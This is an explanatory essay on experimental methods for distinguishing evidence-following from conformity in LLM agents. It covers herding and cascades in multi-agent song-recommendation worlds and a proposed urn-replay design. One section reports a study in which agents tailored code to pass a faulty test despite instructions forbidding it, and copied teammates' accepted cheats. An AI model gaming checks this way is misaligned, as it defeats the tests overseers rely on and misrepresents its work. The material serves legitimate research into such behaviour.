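The outsiders don't know what the advisers guessed. Without the last two columns, the agent that seeks approval and the agent that responds to a cue would look identical. A colleague who doesn't know which agent is which should analyse the results. If the colleague attributes the answers of the agent that follows evidence to conformity pressure, the design needs fixing before anyone uses it on an ordinary agent.

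Instructed agents are an easy test of the analysis because each has a single, strong motive. A harder test could mix their answers, taking 20% from the approval-seeker and 80% from the evidence-follower. When the advisers are uninformed, being observed should then raise the rate of following their advice by about 20 percentage points, and the analysis should recover that figure.

Training a model to have the motive is a more realistic test than stating the motive in the prompt. The experimenter could reward one copy of a model for correct answers and another for pleasing simulated advisers who can see its answers. But the second copy might learn to agree whenever the prompt contains the word "see", so the test should use audience descriptions that never appeared in training.

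Wu and Shi ran a related check on a method for reading motives from a model's internal activity. When the story stated that a whistleblower wanted to harm his colleague, the reading rose to about the level of texts that state this motive. When a sentence instead implied self-interest by making the two men rivals for a job, the model's own rating of that motive rose by 0.50 on their scale, but the internal reading rose by only 0.03. The 0.03 estimate was imprecise, but it suggested that the method might miss implied motives.

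### Why 120 answers are not 120 subjects

A hundred and twenty people in an experiment differ in eyesight and in how nervous they get. When one model answers the same prompt 120 times, its answers differ only because it chooses words partly at random. As *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains, such answers may be independent draws from that model's output, but they aren't independent in the way that different people's answers are. They can show precisely how the model responds to that prompt, but not how it would respond to a reworded version.

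The discount for advisers with correlated errors applies here too. If any two answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, 120 of them are worth

$$\frac{120}{1+0.3\times119}\approx3.3$$

independent ones. At temperature 0, where the answers are nearly identical, they are worth about one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) accordingly treats 5,200 generated answers as eight observations, because they came from eight prompts. It also warns that ignoring the grouping leaves the estimate unchanged and only narrows the interval, which makes the mistake hard to notice.

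Here is a small example with invented numbers. An experimenter compares a named with a secret ballot, using four wordings, five decisions and three models. She runs each combination 20 times per ballot, for 1,200 answers under each, and finds that naming the ballot raises following by 15 points. Suppose that the true effect varies with a standard deviation of 8 points between wordings, 10 between decisions and 12 between models. If about half of the answers follow the crowd, the squared standard error is

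$$\frac{2\times50^2}{1200}+\frac{8^2}{4}+\frac{10^2}{5}+\frac{12^2}{3}=4.2+16+20+48=88.2$$

The interval widens as she takes each source of variation into account.

| Variation included | 95% interval for the 15-point effect |
|---|---|
| Individual answers only | 11 to 19 |
| Also wordings | 6 to 24 |
| Also decisions | 3 to 27 |
| Also models | −3 to 33 |

The effect could be zero once all the variation is included, although it looks well established when only the variation among individual answers is counted. A hundred times as many runs would reduce the margin of error only from 18.4 points to 18.0. Spreading the original 1,200 answers per ballot over 20 wordings and 20 decisions, with one run of each combination, would reduce it to 15.2.

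Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume the variation between models is known, and three models are too few to estimate it. According to *GYROval* (2026), the usual minimum is about 50 groups of related answers, and with 11 to 20 models, tests designed to give false positives 5% of the time give them 8 to 12% of the time.

The word study by Rajasekaran and Vasileiou handled part of this problem well. It collected 197,976 usable answers but based its intervals on differences between model-sentence pairs, of which there were at most 60. Bose's intervals treat the 120 answers in a cell as independent. The jump from 0% to 83.3% is too large to be explained by that assumption. But Bose used only one scenario, so no correction can show whether a different set of invented strings would also have given 39.2%.

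An experimenter can also limit her conclusions to the three models she tested. The differences between models then no longer add uncertainty to their average. With 20 wordings and 20 decisions, her margin of error would be 6.9 points, so a 15-point effect would be clear.

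## Testing the mechanism in groups of interacting agents

Unlike the agents in these calculations, agents in a working team read one another's answers. Each answer becomes part of what the next agent sees, so a chance event early on can determine what the whole group does.

Suppose 720 agents take turns recommending one of two equally good songs, and the totals start at one recommendation each. If each agent picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the total so far, every final split is equally likely. The first song might end up with 90% of the recommendations in one group and 15% in another, although no agent in either group had any reason of its own to prefer it. Any two choices in the same group have a correlation of 1/3, so by the formula for advisers with correlated errors, the 720 choices are worth

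$$\frac{720}{1+719/3}\approx3$$

independent ones. A group of a million agents would also be worth about three.

The group is therefore the unit of analysis, so the experimenter has to start many groups from scratch and treat each group's outcome as one observation. Koessler and colleagues did this with people when they checked whether asking subjects for their beliefs had changed how they guessed. Low-line subjects joined cascades 79% of the time in the three sessions without belief questions and 59% of the time in the three sessions with them. The difference was not significant, but with three sessions in each condition, an exact two-sided rank test can't give a *p* value below 0.10, even if every session in one condition has a higher rate than every session in the other. Six sessions are too few to show that the questions made no difference.

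### Songs in seventeen parallel worlds

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues ran groups of this kind on 13 models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026). They adapted Music Lab, an online market from *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). In that study, 14,341 people could download unknown songs, with or without seeing what others had chosen.

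Each agent had a persona with an age, a country and favourite kinds of music. It saw the titles of 48 songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Each recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent's turn. An AI music generator had written the songs for the experiment, so no model could have learned in training which ones were popular.

Each model filled 17 separate worlds:

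- In one independent world, 1,440 agents saw no counts.
- In eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents each, the counts appeared beside the titles, which were in random order.
- In eight strong-influence worlds of 720 agents each, the most recommended titles also came first.

That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all.

Divergence, the first of two main measures, is the distance between the songs' shares of recommendations in an influenced world and in the independent world. It is zero when the shares match, and would be about 3.0 if a song with a 5% share in the independent world received every recommendation in an influenced one. The 13 models averaged 1.19 under strong influence.

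The second measure, unpredictability, is the average gap between a song's shares in two influenced worlds that ran on the same model. Under strong influence the gap averaged 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points between random halves of the independent world. With 48 songs, the average share is 2.1% and the largest possible gap is 4.2 points, which would occur if all the recommendations in each world went to a single song and no two worlds had the same one.

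Hashemi and colleagues applied the same measures to the Music Lab data. On average, the models diverged about nine times as far as people under weak influence and four times as far under strong influence. Models that reason before answering came closer to the human results. The other models diverged 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence, and their worlds were nearly twice as unpredictable. Three reasoning models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence.

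The comparison with humans is rough, as Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge. People listened to different songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. The reasoning models were also more capable overall, averaging 32 on an index of AI performance compared with 11 for the others, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself made the difference. All 13 models are well behind today's best.

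### What the first thirty agents decided

The table shows how strongly a song's share of recommendations correlated with its share among the first 30 agents in the same world and with its share in the independent world. The first-30 columns count only the choices of later agents.

| Population | Weak influence: first 30 | Weak influence: independent world | Strong influence: first 30 | Strong influence: independent world |
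|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning models | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Other models | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.34 |

With the songs in random order, people's later choices were only weakly related to what the first 30 people liked. The agents mostly reproduced the early ranking in both conditions. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the correlation was 0.998 with the first 30 agents and 0.118 with the independent world.

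Hashemi and colleagues also tested whether each world's recommendations moved closer to the ranking in the independent world over time. They split the recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with that ranking. Among people, the later half matched it better in 15 of 16 worlds. Among the models, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change was about zero under strong influence. Correction might still have occurred in a longer run.

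*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a group of people can recover when many of them follow a popular but worse option. A substantial number resist and choose the better one, which gives later people a reason to resist too. A group made up of copies of one model may have too few agents that resist for this to happen, even if the copies have different personas.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports the opposite relation between capability and cascades. In its results, small models agreed with one another about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. The paper attributes this to cascades. But copies of one strong model that read the same evidence might agree that often without seeing one another's answers,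 so agreement alone doesn't show that a cascade occurred. Hashemi and colleagues' independent world provides the baseline needed to test such a claim.

### Why the song counts do not reveal a motive

The song experiment is strong evidence that agents imitate a count and that the imitation feeds on itself. Several motives could be behind it.

An agent could have treated the counts as evidence, because the prompt asked whether it would recommend each song *to others*, and what others have liked is relevant to that question. But no song is the right answer, so researchers can't calculate how much a count should have changed an agent's recommendation, as they can in an urn experiment.

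The counts may also have worked by directing the agents' attention. Agents could recommend only songs they had opened, so if they opened the popular ones and then judged the lyrics on their merits, those songs would still have received more recommendations. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents open 12 songs instead of four, the average divergence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, which fits this account. Under strong influence, the agents might also have preferred titles near the top of the list. Most models showed little such preference in the independent world, and it can't be the whole explanation because the weak-influence worlds listed songs in random order. Hashemi and colleagues suggest testing for it directly by listing the least popular songs first.

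Conformity pressure seems the least likely explanation, since each recommendation was visible only as part of a total and the prompt offered no reward for agreeing. But the experiment had no condition that let other agents see who had recommended what, so it can't show how much pressure would have added. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned popularity in all its reasoning logs, which suggests that it used the counts but doesn't show why.

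### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents copying reward hacking, which their instructions forbade. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in its grading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on six commercial models, although about 80% of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

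Each agent got a programming task with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests and required the agent to report the problem if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it tailored its code anyway, for example by making it return the wrong answer that the faulty test required. In most of the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled accepted or rejected.

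Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In live teams, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat.

An agent that sees a teammate's cheat accepted might learn that cheating pays or that it is normal in this team. To separate the effect of the label from that of the example, Vaid showed fresh agents a real cheater's code and changed only how the record described it. When the cheat was labelled accepted, 96% of agents copied it. The share was 68% when the record also included an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled rejected. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them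 cheated.

The teammate had cheated in every version, so cheating looked equally common in all of them. The drop from 96% to 68% must come from the information about consequences in the label and the audit. However, "accepted" may mean both that the cheat will pass and that whoever runs the team allows it. Vaid favours the second reading, but the design doesn't separate the two.

The agents that copied a rejected cheat may have done so because they expected it to work, rather than because it seemed normal. They could run the visible tests themselves and watch the cheat pass, so the label may not have convinced them that it would fail. The record also gave them code that passed a test every honest program failed. Four other comparisons help to narrow down the possible reasons for copying.

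| What the agent saw | Cheated | Comparison | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, and no teammate's work | 30 of 68 | 4 of 68 with an empty record and no such sentence | Agents can learn that cheating pays without an example |
| Six honest teammates whose code had failed | 14% | 0% with an empty record | Some cheat after learning that honesty doesn't pay |
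| A working cheat with no author | 12 of 60 | 4 of 60 with no cheat | A method helps, even without a teammate |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 84 of 84 | 72 of 84 when the record called it the agent's own earlier attempt | Seeing someone else cheat adds something |

The last comparison comes closest to testing normality, because the code and its acceptance are the same and only the code's author differs. Changing the author raised cheating by 14 percentage points, to 100%. The true effect could be larger, since the rate could not rise any further, but most agents cheated even without a teammate's example.

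If agents were following a norm, they should also cheat more as more teammates break the rule. For GPT-5.6 Terra, whose cheating rate had room to rise, the first accepted cheat raised the rate from 17% to 58%, and two more raised it to 68%. With 78 agents in each condition, the second increase could easily be chance. Together, these results favour the explanation that agents learn that cheating pays or is permitted, and how to do it, over the explanation that they learn it is normal.

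A sharper test would show agents records in which either one or five of six teammates had cheated, and in which the cheaters had either gained or lost points. If agents learn from the records that cheating gains points, five cheaters who lost points should persuade almost no agents to cheat. If agents learn that cheating is normal, five cheaters should persuade more agents than one would, whether or not the cheaters gained points. This change would still not test for conformity pressure, because Vaid never varied whether teammates would see what the agent submitted.

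Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, in which every agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents to 30% over three rounds. On the second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule. Two problems are too few to estimate how often cheating spreads, although the more than 9,000 submissions show in detail what happened in these networks.

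### Replaying one history to fresh agents

Vaid's method of replaying a real record and changing one feature at a time can also separate evidence from pressure. The task needs a right answer, and the experimenter has to vary the audience as well as the evidence, as in the two-by-two design. With the two-to-one urns, the test would run as follows:

1. Run many live groups of ten agents. Each agent draws a ball, sees the running count of guesses and names an urn. Keep a group that ended with eight guesses for A and two for B.
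2. Show that count to fresh agents, each in its own context and holding a ball that points to B. Each answers eleventh and last, so it has no later agents to help.
3. Tell half of them that the ten members drew balls, and the other half that the members chose by tossing coins. To make the second statement true, have groups of agents report coin tosses until one produces the same count, and only then choose the urn.
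4. Tell half of the agents in each condition that the ten members will see their answer and name, and the other half that no other agent will.
5. Repeat the real-count conditions with a public report that names B. The prompt says that such reports are right 90% of the time and that all ten members have seen this one.

If the members follow the standard theory and trust their own ball in a tie, an 8-to-2 count always arises the same way. Two pairs of guesses cancel out, two more guesses for A start a cascade, and the last four agents copy. The count gives only as much evidence as two balls, so the odds on A are 4 to 1, and the fresh agent's own ball lowers them to 2 to 1. Real agents won't follow the theory exactly, so the experimenter should check in the live groups how often A was correct after such a count.

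A report that is right 90% of the time divides the odds of A by 9. That leaves odds of 2 to 9, or an 18% chance of A, so an agent that weighs the evidence correctly will switch to B. An agent that mistakes all ten guesses for independent evidence starts from a lead of six balls, or odds of 64 to 1. Its own ball lowers the odds to 32 to 1 and the report lowers them to about 3.6 to 1, so it still thinks A is 78% likely.

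The table lists the answer expected from each kind of agent. The approval seeker follows its own evidence when nobody is watching, and the last kind of agent names whichever urn is ahead in the count.

| Condition | Weighs evidence correctly | Counts every guess as independent | Seeks the members' approval | Copies the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real count, answer hidden | A | A | B | A |
| Coin-toss count, answer hidden | B | B | B | A |
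| Real count, answer seen | A | A | A | A |
| Coin-toss count, answer seen | B | B | A | A |
| Real count, answer hidden, report for B | B | A | B | A |
| Real count, answer seen, report for B | B | A | A | A |

The fourth row gives the clearest sign of pressure, provided the agent answers B when its answer is hidden. But an agent may doubt that members who tossed coins would mind being contradicted, so a small effect in that row is only weak evidence against pressure.

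### When a cascade survives the public signal

Bikhchandani and colleagues argued that cascades, unlike conformity that rests on sanctions, are brittle, so the public report looks like the decisive step. If a cascade survives a strong report, it seems that pressure must be sustaining it.

The last row of the table shows the flaw. Three of the four agents answer A after the report, but only one of them cares about approval.

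People have kept cascades going in the same way under very little pressure. Koessler and colleagues' isolated high-line subjects, who had the better signals, broke a cascade of five or more identical guesses only 15% of the time when their own signal contradicted it. Koessler and colleagues also reexamined sessions in which Anderson and Holt had added public draws after the fourth guess. The cascade collapsed in only 5 of the 13 situations in which subjects had several draws against it. Counting copied guesses as fresh evidence could explain much of this persistence. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) adds to the evidence that people make that mistake.

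Three additions to the replay would help explain a cascade that survives. The experimenter can use a report that is right 99% of the time, which should persuade even an agent that counts every guess, because it lowers that agent's probability of A to 24%. The experimenter can also ask separate copies of the agent for the probability of A, which should stay high if the agent has miscounted and fall if it is hiding its view. Finally, the experimenter can give the report to an agent that holds a ball for A and has seen no count. If that agent doesn't switch to B, it doesn't believe the report.

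A collapse doesn't rule out pressure either. Once all ten members have seen that the evidence favours B, an approval seeker may switch because it expects them to forgive dissent. To test for this, the experimenter can show the same report to the fresh agent alone and tell it that the members haven't seen it. An agent that follows evidence should respond the same way to both versions, while an approval seeker should switch only when the members have seen the report too.

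### From single answers back to whole groups

A replay measures how one agent responds to one history, but it doesn't show whether such responses explain what live groups do. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, showed that these responses can explain group behavior. They asked a small open model, Mistral 7B, whether it would share a political post that some of its contacts had shared, and repeated each question 200 times to estimate the probability of sharing. Simulations that used only these probabilities closely predicted how posts spread through networks of 1,000 live agents, including how many initial sharers a post needed to spread widely.

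The predictions failed when Baumann and Starnini ignored the number of contacts. An agent with 2 of 10 contacts sharing a post almost never shared it, while an agent with 20 of 100 shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The experimenter therefore has to replay many histories that vary both the number of contacts sharing and the group size. Baumann and Starnini's agents also had no memory of their earlier decisions, and replays for agents with memory would need to include those decisions.

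Agents can also react to false histories. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) reversed the popularity ranking of songs in a market with 12,207 people, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time. Feedback can evidently sustain a ranking after its original cause has gone, so the final state of a group is weak evidence of what started it.

Experiments with live groups are still necessary, because a preference too weak to change most individual answers can change a group's final choice. Suppose an audience affects agents only in ties, when agreeing with the others doesn't lower their chance of being right. If agents follow their own ball in a tie, 20% of groups settle on the wrong urn. If they side with the others, everyone copies the first agent, and 33% of groups settle on the wrong urn. An 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 170 groups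 with an audience and 170 without, regardless of group size.
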